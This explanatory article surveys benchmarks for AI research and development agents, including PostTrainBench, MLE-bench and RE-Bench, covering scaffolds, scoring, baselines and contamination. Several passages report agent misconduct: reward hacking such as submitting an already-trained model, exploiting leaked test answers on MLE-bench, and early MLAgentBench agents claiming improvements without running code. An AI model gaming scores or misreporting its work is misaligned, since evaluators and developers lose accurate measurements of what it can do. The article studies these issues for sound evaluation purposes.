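# Benchmarks for AI research and development tasks

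## What is a benchmark for AI research and development?

A benchmark for AI research and development (AI R&D) is a standard test of how well an AI system does the work of building and improving AI systems. That work includes training models, speeding up code, inventing methods, checking published results and answering open questions. The system being tested is nearly always an agent, meaning a language model that acts in steps, running code and using tools until it stops or its budget runs out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 evaluations and demonstrations of this kind, all from 2024 or later.

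### One task from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions and answers questions. In one task, the agent receives Gemma-3-4B, a small raw model from Google, and the name of a target test, HumanEval, which measures whether a model can complete short Python functions from a written description. The agent has ten hours, an internet connection and one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings.

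The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the program that computes the score, or train any model except the one supplied. At the end it submits a trained model, which the researchers run on HumanEval. The score is the share of functions the model completes correctly.

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one attempt, by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and tried the raw model on 20 questions, of which it got none right. It then searched the web for a collection of programming exercises and wrote a training script, with a filter to remove any exercise that looked like a HumanEval question. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was far too large, and the command timed out after nearly six hours with 38 per cent of the work done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished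 training, found a missing configuration file and measured a score of 28.7 per cent on 150 questions. With 48 minutes left it trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3 per cent. The attempt took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and the model usage cost $4.62.

### Task, agent, budget, scorer

Most benchmarks in this field have the same parts. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a triple (R, T, g), optionally run under a budget B. R is the starter repository, the folder of code and data the agent starts with. T is the written description of the goal. The grader g takes the state of the agent's folder, s, and returns a score, v = g(s).

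One of their tasks concerns the tokenisation of materials science text, which means cutting the text into the pieces a language model processes. R holds the datasets and some earlier methods. T contains the goal and a table of existing results, with an empty row for the agent's own. The grader computes F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms, on 12 sub-tasks. B is 12 hours and $10 of model usage. The HumanEval task fits the same scheme, with R almost empty.

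The triple leaves out the agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold gives the model a record of everything that has happened so far, runs the command that the model writes in response, adds the output to the record and repeats the process. Over a long attempt, the record becomes too long for the model to handle. The scaffold in ResearchGym therefore has the model summarize its work at about 140,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), clears the conversation and restarts from the summary. It also reminds the model of the elapsed time after every five actions.

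These details can matter as much as the model. Rank and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in two scaffolds, and it scored an average of about 20 per cent in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 per cent in an open-source one. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when a headline mentions only the model.

Budgets for time, computing power and model usage vary widely. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs about $4 on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published studies, and about $466 on PaperBench, where they rebuild a published paper's experiments from scratch. Kirgis and colleagues allowed an agent six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus processor time, for a single research question.

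The scorer turns the agent's output into a score. It can be a program, a person, or a rubric (a marking scheme) that somebody applies. When a language model does the marking, it is called an LLM judge. PostTrainBench uses both a program and an LLM judge. The program computes the test result, and the judge looks for cheating. If the judge finds any, the attempt gets only the score of the untrained model. The judge is there to catch reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. For example, an agent that downloaded Google's finished version of Gemma and submitted it would score very well.

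Scores also depend on what the scorer can see. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one AI reviewer grade 117 agent-written papers from the manuscripts alone, while other AI reviewers could also open the code and logs. The reviewers with this access gave each agent's papers lower average scores.

Finally, a score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A human baseline is the result people achieved on the same task under stated conditions, and those conditions affect what the comparison means. MLE-bench, a set of 75 contests from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, compares agents with the contestants on the original leaderboards. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, compares them with experts who worked under time limits. ResearchGym uses the results published in the source papers, and PostTrainBench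 uses the finished models that companies released. The last two comparisons are looser. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one processor to train a model for a single test, such as HumanEval, while the official version of Gemma was made with more time and hardware and for more than one test.

### How to read a score

Raw results come in different units, so benchmark designers often convert them to a normalised score, which rescales a result between two reference points:

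normalised score = (agent's result − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The choice of reference points can determine whether a result looks good or bad. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's result by the published result, which amounts to using a lower reference of zero. On their task about continual learning (teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones), the best of three attempts with GPT-5 reached 80.42 per cent accuracy against a published 88.01 per cent. The ratio is 0.91, which makes the agent seem close to the published result. But the strongest earlier method, whose code the agent had in its folder from the start, reaches 86.75 per cent, so the agent did worse than a method it already had. With that method as the lower reference, the same attempt scores about −5.

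A task is contaminated when its solution is in the model's training data or the model can find it online. To limit contamination, Garikaparthi and colleagues tested a model whose training data ended in September 2024 on tasks from papers at 2025 conferences. They also blocked 160 web addresses where an agent might have found the answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

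Reproduction means obtaining a paper's results again with the original code and data, as in CORE-Bench. Replication means obtaining them with newly written code, as in PaperBench, and is much more work.

Some evaluators also convert results into a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may need only minutes.

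### The stages of a research project

An AI research project has roughly seven stages: choosing a question, proposing a method, writing the code, running the experiments, interpreting the results, deciding whether to continue or start again, and writing up the work. Researchers repeat the middle stages many times.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser list: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running experiments, and analysing results. Zhang and colleagues add writing and reviewing the paper. Neither list has a separate entry for deciding to abandon an approach. Both should, because a researcher who cannot tell that an idea has failed will spend the rest of the budget on it. Kirgis and colleagues count the ability to make this decision among those that existing benchmarks miss.

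In the HumanEval attempt, the researchers chose the question before the agent started. The agent picked the method, wrote the code and ran it. It interpreted its results only in the narrow sense of reading off a percentage. It made one real change to its approach, which was to use less data, and it did not write up its work.

The table sorts the main families of benchmarks in the same way, with one example of each.

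| Family | Example | Stages the agent carries out | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions | MLE-bench | Method, code, experiments | The competition's metric |
| Timed research engineering | RE-Bench | Method, code, experiments | A program for each problem |
| Model training | PostTrainBench | Method, code, experiments | A test of the trained model; an LLM judge for cheating |
| Invention of methods | ResearchGym | Method, code, experiments | The metrics of the source paper |
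| Reproduction | CORE-Bench | Experiments, with the authors' code | A program |
| Replication | PaperBench | Code, experiments | An LLM judge with a detailed rubric |
| Whole papers | ResearchArena, the test by Zhang and colleagues | All seven, within a given field | AI reviewers, then human inspection |
| Shadow evaluation | The study by Kirgis and colleagues | All except the choice of question | Authors of an unpublished paper on the same question |

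The first four families cover the same stages and differ mainly in how much they demand at each. A Kaggle contestant can do well by carefully tuning a familiar method, whereas ResearchGym withholds the published method and the agent has to find one at least as good. All four test interpretation and the decision to start again only indirectly, through their effect on the final score, and hardly any benchmarks test the choice of research question.

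Similarly, 22 of the 31 entries in the survey by Kirgis and colleagues fall under headings where scoring relies mostly on a fixed metric or an automatic check. Five others rely on an LLM judge, and four on human reviewers.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

A task is verifiable if an automatic check or a fixed metric can establish whether the agent succeeded. Post-training Gemma for HumanEval is a clear example. The agent has great freedom in how it does the work, but everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as doing it well.

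In open-ended research, neither the method nor the standard of success is agreed in advance. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, asked an agent to study a language model's "personas", meaning its stable patterns of behaviour. The question was whether personas can be broken down, measured and controlled as positions in a space of traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The agent had to deliver a method for shifting the model's behaviour, evidence on whether the traits vary independently, and at least one test on a behaviour that it had not trained for.

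No metric settles an open-ended research question. In a study of language models' traits, for example, a program can count the cheerful words in a model's output, but the agent must establish whether that count measures cheerfulness. It must also decide which traits to study and which rival techniques make a fair comparison. If the method being studied fails, the agent has to be able to tell whether it has discovered something about language models or run an experiment too small to detect anything. An agent can raise a fixed score by hill-climbing, which means trying many small changes and keeping those that help, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding what evidence would answer a question.

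In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors, who have already spent months on the problem, grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer because it is not yet public. This method is harder to scale than MLE-bench, which has 75 competitions that a program can score again for every new model. The shadow evaluation covered two papers, since each took an expert days to review.

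Researchers use the word "open-ended" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the problems in RE-Bench because an agent may solve them by any method, while Kirgis and colleagues class the same problems as verifiable because a program scores them. The second usage is more helpful, because many of these benchmarks leave the method open but few require the agent to work out for itself what a good answer would be.

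### Why people build these tests

AI companies need a way to measure how close their models are to being able to do AI R&D, and benchmarks can provide one. In their safety frameworks, the companies commit to taking precautions once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and the ability to do AI R&D is one of these thresholds.

Forecasters also want to know whether agents can do AI research. Many predictions of very rapid AI progress depend on a feedback loop, described by Chan and colleagues, in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock, faster than people do. A shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI systems into real organisations could slow the loop, but it cannot start unless agents can do the research.

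Benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look of how much agents can speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues object that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out generating and ranking ideas, and that nobody knows how directly higher scores translate into faster work inside a company. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended research. If companies make most of their gains through incremental improvements on well-specified objectives, agents could speed up AI progress a great deal while remaining poor at choosing questions and judging answers.

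## What do Kaggle-style benchmarks measure?

Each Kaggle competition provides a dataset, a prediction problem and a metric, and teams compete for the best score. Finished competitions are convenient for building benchmarks because they already have a scorer and a long list of human results.

### MLAgentBench and the 10 per cent rule

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) contained 13 tasks, six of them from Kaggle. Three used standard datasets, such as the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Two came from current research, including BabyLM, where the agent trains a language model on only 10 million words. In the last two, the agent had to make slow code run faster. In most tasks the agent started with a simple working program, and an attempt succeeded if the final result was at least 10 per cent better than that program's. Each agent made eight attempts at each task, usually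 with a limit of five hours and 50 actions.

The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5 per cent of attempts. It succeeded every time at predicting house prices and never on BabyLM. In early trials, agents often edited a file and reported an improvement without running the code.

A fixed improvement is a poor measure because its difficulty depends on how weak the starting program is. A 10 per cent gain is well within reach for a program with 60 per cent accuracy but impossible for one with 95 per cent. Two of the Kaggle tasks, on house prices and on a fictional spaceship's passengers, had no starting model, so it is unclear how the rule applied to them. The same question appears in a stray note in one of the paper's table captions. Those are also the only two tasks on which Claude 3 Opus succeeded in all eight attempts.

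### How MLE-bench turns a competition into a test

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, compares agents with people. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They removed the community competitions, which go through less vetting, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. A competition needed a clear description, a metric that a program could compute offline, and training and test data of the same kind. They kept 75 for the benchmark and seven more for developing agents.

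They also sorted the 75 competitions by how long they thought an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The Low group (under two hours) has 22, the Medium group (two to ten hours) has 38, and the High group (more than ten hours) has 15.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, the researchers held out part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set and hid its answers from the agent. Some competitions needed a different split. For one on lung disease, they held out whole patients, and for one on fashion purchases, the last seven days of sales. A few of the new test sets are tiny. The one for finding structures in kidney tissue has three samples, and the one for detecting ink on ancient scrolls has one. To check that the old and new test sets were comparable, the researchers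 compared an example submission's scores on both.

The agent receives the description and the data and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. In one competition, it must predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. It trains a model on molecules with known answers, then submits a table with an identifier and a predicted number for each pair. The predictions must come from a trained model, not from the agent's own knowledge. The agent can check the file's format as often as it likes, but it does not see a score. Human contestants usually do, since Kaggle often lets them submit up to five entries a day to a public leaderboard.

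A program then computes the competition's metric on the hidden answers and finds the place that this score would have earned on the old leaderboard. MLE-bench uses Kaggle's private leaderboard, because contestants sometimes tune their entries to the public one. The agent receives a medal according to Kaggle's own rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
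| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least a bronze medal, the top 100 at least a silver, and the top 14 a gold (ten places plus 0.2 per cent of the number of teams). With 50 teams, the top 20 earn at least a bronze, so an agent can win a medal by just making the top 40 per cent.

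The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A bronze therefore counts the same as a gold, and finishing 201st out of 2,000, just below the bronze cutoff, counts the same as a crashed run. A perfect score would still be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions when the benchmark came out.

### Scores since 2024

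In the first experiments, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts. The older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 per cent with AIDE, 4.4 per cent with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands, and 0.8 per cent with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. One reason for the difference between scaffolds is that AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out or the model has produced 500 versions, while agents in the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

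More attempts helped a great deal. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent won medals in c of n runs at a competition, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, an agent with medals in 2 of 16 runs has a pass@1 of 12.5 per cent and a pass@8 of about 77 per cent. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview rose from 16.9 per cent with one attempt to 34.1 per cent with eight. This figure flatters the agent, though, because it assumes that someone can tell which of the eight files did best on the hidden test.

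Raising the time limit from 24 to 100 hours helped less, increasing GPT-4o's score from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent. Removing its GPU or adding a second one made no clear difference, and the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that GPT-4o had tried to use the second.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) calls MLE-bench the de facto standard for agents of this kind, and many teams have submitted results. OpenAI keeps the official leaderboard in *mle bench*, alongside the benchmark's code. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026.

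| Scaffold | Models | Hours | Medals, Low group | Medals, all 75 | Uses leaked test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (October 2024) | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9% | 17.1% | Not marked |
| AIRA-dojo (May 2025) | o3 | 24 | 55.0% | 31.6% | Not marked |
| ML-Master 2.0 (December 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8% | 56.4% | Not marked |
| PiEvolve (January 2026) | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 80.3% | 61.3% | Not marked |
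| MLEvolve (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 80.3% | 61.3% | Not marked |
| LoongFlow (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 24 | 77.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
| Disarray (February 2026) | Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 24 | 90.9% | 77.8% | Yes |

The last column concerns mistakes in the benchmark itself. In at least four competitions, the agent's files reveal the test answers. In a competition about requests for free pizza, for instance, one field names the person who gave the pizza, which shows that the request succeeded. OpenAI has postponed fixes until a second version so that existing results stay comparable. For now, it marks an entry if the team reports that its agent used such leaks, so an agent with an unmarked entry may still have used them.

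Four competitions out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score. That could fully explain LoongFlow's lead of 1.3 points over the best unmarked entries, but not Disarray's lead of 16. Unless there are more leaks than OpenAI lists, most of Disarray's lead must come from something else, perhaps its combination of four models.

The scaffold accounts for much of the progress. With o1-preview and 24 hours, a scaffold called R&D-Agent won medals in 22.4 per cent of attempts, against 17.1 per cent for AIDE. The difference may be larger with newer models. *MARS* (2026) reports that AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro Preview won medals in 17.8 per cent of attempts at the High group, whereas Leeroo, a scaffold that runs mainly on the same model, has 40 per cent on the leaderboard. This comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. More time also helps at least some agents. PiEvolve won medals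 in 52 per cent of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3 per cent with 24.

A full run of MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours, so many researchers run only part of it, most often the Low group, also called MLE-bench Lite. Scores on Lite are much higher: AIRA-dojo scores 55.0 per cent on Lite and 31.6 per cent on the full benchmark. Readers who compare a Lite score with a full score can therefore mistake the difference for a large improvement in the agent.

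The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Meta on a subset of 30 competitions and preferred percentile rank to medals. An entry in place R among N entries has a percentile rank of 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1). After 24 hours, AIRA2, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight graphics processors, had an average percentile rank of 81.5, against 72.7 for a rival called CobraAgent, which had one processor. But CobraAgent had a higher medal rate, 78.9 per cent against 72.2, while AIRA2 had a much higher gold medal rate, 41.1 per cent against 16.7. It is hard to say which agent did better without deciding whether a gold should count for more than a bronze.

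### Search by validation score

An agent never sees its test score, so it guides its work with a validation score instead. To get this score, it trains a model on part of the training data and measures the model's performance on the rest. AIDE specifies five-fold cross-validation, in which a program splits the data into five parts, trains five times, holding back a different part each time, and averages the results.

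*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes the process as a search through possible programs. AIDE first has the language model draft several complete programs. It then prompts the model to make a single measurable change to the one with the best validation score, such as adding a new feature or using a different training schedule. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the program. Each prompt for a new draft or improvement includes a running summary of earlier designs and their scores. Finally, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score.

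The trouble is that a validation score is partly luck. Write program i's validation score as

vᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ

where tᵢ is how good the program really is and eᵢ is a random error. Picking the largest v tends to pick a program with a large e. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped with a standard deviation of one point. On average the largest of the 100 errors will be about 2.5 points, so the winner will look like an 82.5 per cent program and then score about 80 on the test. With more programs, the expected overstatement grows.

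The inflated score can lead the agent to choose the wrong program, though it does not itself earn a medal, because MLE-bench grades the test predictions. A program with a true accuracy of 81 per cent can easily lose to one with a true 80 per cent and a lucky score, and the agent may then spend its remaining hours improving the worse program. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues saw a sign of this in their 100-hour runs, where GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell as AIDE replaced a better program with a worse one.

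Toledo and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how many more medals agents would have won on MLE-bench Lite by submitting the program with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. This is a large difference, given that their best agent in the main experiments won medals in 47.7 per cent of attempts. It is probably an upper limit on the gain from better selection, though, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

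They called the problem overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted too closely to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an overlapping team, later argued that most of the problem was noise in how agents scored their own programs. In the usual set-up, the agent writes its own scoring code and may split the data differently for each program, so one program can beat another because its validation examples were easier. A bug can also give a program a perfect score, which no correctly scored program can beat.

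To test this, they fixed the data split in advance. The agent could train on 80 per cent of the labelled data. A separate system scored every program on another 10 per cent, whose answers the agent could not see, and used the last 10 per cent only to choose the final submission. Scoring every program on the same examples removes much of the luck from the comparison, because an easy or hard batch affects all the scores in roughly the same way.

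The change had a large effect. With fixed splits and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the agent's average percentile rank rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. With self-reported scores, it did not improve over the same period, going from 56.8 to 56.3. The researchers also tried choosing the final program by its score on the data that had guided the search. Overfitting to those data should have made this clearly worse than choosing on the untouched 10 per cent, but the difference was marginal. This is good evidence against overfitting in these runs, although the researchers expect that it could still appear with more computing power.

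Self-reported scores are still in use. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes an agent that submits whichever version of its program had the best validation score when the agent produced it, without checking again at the end. A language model reads that score from the program's printed output.

### Has the model seen the answers?

All 75 competitions are public, and the winners often explained their methods online, so a model could have been trained on those explanations. The datasets can leak into training too. In early experiments, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset. The benchmark excludes datasets that are widely used outside Kaggle.

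The MLE-bench researchers measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, using the average probability the model gave to each successive token. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove Kaggle's name and other recognisable details. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4 per cent of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 per cent with the originals.

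A plagiarism detector compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition. No submission exceeded the 60 per cent similarity threshold for human review. A language model also searched the logs for broken rules. It flagged 14.1 per cent of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, without a trained model, but human reviewers found that all were false alarms.

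These results make it unlikely that the 2024 agents copied solutions outright. They are weaker evidence against borrowed strategy, because an agent could learn from a winner's post which kind of model to use and still write entirely new code. Both the familiarity test and the test with disguised descriptions covered only GPT-4o, and the researchers do not guarantee that the results hold for later models.

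The 2024 agents won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would harder problems. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues note that the recent competitions are often more difficult. The results from MLAgentBench are ambiguous in the same way. Claude 3 Opus failed every attempt at three of the benchmark's four recent Kaggle challenges but succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts at the fourth. It also failed at tasks where recency was not the obvious obstacle, such as speeding up a slow program.

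### What the format leaves out

Kaggle organisers do much of the hard work before a competition opens by deciding what to predict, collecting and labelling the data, and choosing the metric. The selection rules for MLE-bench then favour the tidiest competitions. In AI research, as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no clear problem statement, and working out which data and metric to use is part of the job. Competitors still do real engineering when they prepare large datasets, manage long training runs and find out why a model performs badly.

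The subject matter is also quite different from the work of developing leading AI systems. The competitions include identifying dog breeds, detecting whale calls and finding icebergs in satellite data, and few involve training language models. Skill at one kind of prediction problem may not even transfer to another. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested the agents AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent on medical-imaging challenges that required them to manage the whole process, including data preparation. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts, even with models such as GPT-5. The failures came from gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering.

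MLE-bench also uses fixed metrics that do not measure whether a method is new. The tasks in MLGym and AIRS-Bench are closer to research and test whether agents can improve on published methods.

A medal on MLE-bench places an agent's result among old human results, but it does not show how the agent would compare with an expert who had the same tools and the same 24 hours. o1-preview averaged seven gold medals per run, while Kaggle requires five for its title of Grandmaster. But some of those competitions never awarded medals, and the test data differ. The agent also often had newer tools than the contestants. For example, a team that entered an image competition in 2013 could not download a model from 2024. The contestants, however, often had weeks or months where the agent had a day. The timed experts in RE-Bench offer a closer comparison.

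## How do agents compare with human experts given equal time?

RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same problems and the same number of hours. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, released it in November 2024. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes RE-Bench's purpose as measuring whether agents can automate one day of machine-learning engineering.

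### The seven problems

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains seven problems, each with a starting solution that leaves a lot of room for improvement. "Loss" in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Problem | What the participant has to do | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a training script run faster without changing its result | Running time |
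| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations has been scrambled | Loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without some of the usual mathematical operations | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the prediction |
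| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot that answers questions | Win rate against other answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write the prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming puzzles | Share of puzzles solved |

These tasks are much closer to the daily work of an AI company than identifying dog breeds is. For example, METR calls writing fast kernels a concrete bottleneck in AI development.

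In Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant gets a working script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on new examples. The participant tries to make the script faster on a machine with several H100 processors, and may rewrite both the script and LLM Foundry, the open-source training library it uses. The new script must produce almost the same model as the original, which rules out shortcuts such as training on fewer examples. A program scores each attempt by running the new script, timing it and comparing the resulting model with the expected one.

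Participants can run the scorer during the attempt, so the natural way to work is to find out what takes the most time, change something and measure again. The exception is the Scaling Law Experiment, which hides the score because participants are meant to make a good prediction without testing it. In MLE-bench, by contrast, agents never see a test score.

### Turning seconds into a score

Wijk and colleagues normalise each result so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution, written by a person, gets 1. For Optimize LLM Foundry, they use the logarithm of the running time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, gives 300 seconds for the original script and 94 seconds for the reference solution. A script that takes t seconds therefore scores

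ln(300 / t) / ln(300 / 94)

At 168 seconds the score is about 0.5. Without the logarithm it would be 0.64. With the logarithm, each halving of the running time earns the same number of points, which is sensible because going from 100 seconds to 50 is usually harder than from 300 to 250.

A score can exceed 1. Google's model cut the script's running time to 47 seconds, for a score of 1.60 with the logarithm and 1.23 without it. The model card instead describes the result as double the human-normalised baseline score. That matches the ratio of the two running times, 94 to 47, but neither normalised score, so it is unclear which scale Google used.

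### The human baseline

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. It recruited them from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students in machine learning. About 82 per cent of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24 per cent matched or beat the reference solution.

A score of 1 is well above what a typical expert achieved in a day. The expert baseline includes 71 attempts across seven problems, or only about ten per problem. The experts also had not seen the problems before, whereas an engineer at an AI company would often already know the code.

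### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 32 hours could pay for a single run of 32 hours, four runs of eight hours, or 64 runs of half an hour. If the participant makes several runs, only the best one counts. This is called best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. For a total budget T and runs of length L,

best-of-k score = expected highest score among k = T / L independent runs

Repeated short runs can work very well for an erratic agent. Suppose a two-hour run has a 10 per cent chance of producing an excellent solution and otherwise achieves nothing. The chance that at least one of 16 such runs produces an excellent solution is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. A single 32-hour run does better only if the agent can use the extra 30 hours to learn from its failures.

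Someone can usually tell which attempt did best, unlike on MLE-bench. For example, an engineer who wanted a faster script could start 16 agents, time all 16 scripts and keep the fastest. Choosing the best of k attempts is much less useful for research where checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

People can benefit from best-of-k too. The human result at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts. If each attempt has a 24 per cent chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four does so is about 67 per cent. This calculation treats all seven problems as equally hard, which they aren't. The 32-hour result therefore doesn't show what one expert could do in 32 hours. An expert who kept going might do better than four who each started from scratch, or might stay stuck on a bad idea.

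The two-hour comparison has the opposite weakness. All the experts were working towards an eight-hour deadline, so one who sensibly spent the first two hours reading the code would have had no results yet.

### The 2024 result

METR's main agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With a total budget of two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

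Wijk and colleagues attribute the agents' early lead to speed and knowledge. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, at much lower cost, and they knew a lot about machine learning. On the kernel problem, one agent wrote a faster program than any of the experts did. But most agent runs made little progress, and the agents were bad at building on their earlier work. They tended to hold on to wrong assumptions despite contrary evidence, and they sometimes left old processes running that used up memory they needed. Agents therefore gained more from starting again than from continuing, while people kept improving as they came to understand the problem.

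The crossover between two and eight hours described the models of late 2024, which are now long out of date.

### Results since then

The most recent RE-Bench scores in the system cards and reports covered here come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google left out the two problems that need internet access, the GPT-2 chatbot and the programming puzzles. The agent had 32 hours for each of the other five, divided into 16 two-hour runs. Google actually made 24 runs per problem, repeatedly drew random samples of 16, and took the highest score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment it used the average score instead, because the agent cannot see its score on that problem and so could not pick its best run.

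Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the older Gemini 2.5 models on three of the problems, but scored about twice as high on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment. By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reported an average human-normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro.

With an average of 1.27, the agent now appears to beat a solution that only 24 per cent of expert attempts matched. The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, because the agent's score is mostly a best of 16 and theirs are for single attempts. The agent's average also depends heavily on one problem. If Google used the same five problems as before and counted the 47-second script as 2, the other four average about 1.09.

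Google concluded that both models remained below its alert threshold, the level at which it would look more closely at whether a model had become dangerous. A model can outscore the reference solution and still fall below this threshold because Google is watching for a much more demanding capability, the ability to fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google treats RE-Bench as a narrow sample of that work. On this reasoning, a low score is good evidence that a model cannot speed up AI research much, but a high score does not settle whether it can. The argument is sound, but it means that RE-Bench becomes less informative for this purpose as scores rise. Neither document gives the threshold as a number, so outsiders cannot tell how close the models are.

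Five problems are also very few, so both good and bad results on them call for caution. When OpenAI's o3 did worse than other models on METR's version of RE-Bench in 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against reading much into the result because it covered only five tasks.

### From RE-Bench to the time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, combines RE-Bench with many other tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks: the seven RE-Bench problems, 97 software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 short tasks that take one to 30 seconds. The short tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, make it possible to measure models as old as GPT-2.

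The researchers first work out how long each task takes a skilled person. They pay professionals to attempt it, discard the failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the remaining times. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours. If they have no human times for a task, they estimate how long it would take.

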